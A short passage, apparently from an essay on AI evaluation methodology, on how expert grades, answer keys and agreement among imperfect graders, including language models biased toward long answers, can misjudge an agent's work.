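Expert grades can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In one of Zheng and Hsu's tasks, the agent reported a one-sided *p*-value of 0.006, while the answer key had the two-sided value, 0.012. The human reviewer followed the same 3% rule as the software, so had to count a possibly defensible choice of method as a mismatch. Collecting more of these labels would not show whether the agent is a good statistician.

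Some methods use no trusted grades and instead infer each grader's error rate from how several imperfect graders agree. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents one that assumes the graders' errors are independent after accounting for the true answer and observable features of the task, such as its difficulty. Several language models that all tend to give higher grades to long answers could easily break that assumption. The paper recommends correction with trusted grades when an evaluator can collect them and independence is doubtful.

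Sometimes no single set of grades deserves that trust. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, acknowledges that another group of expert evaluators would produce different numbers. The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers are an extreme case. The estimated pass rate would be close to 100% if corrected with one psychiatrist's grades and close to zero if corrected with another's. Both estimates would be statistically unbiased and could have narrow margins of error.
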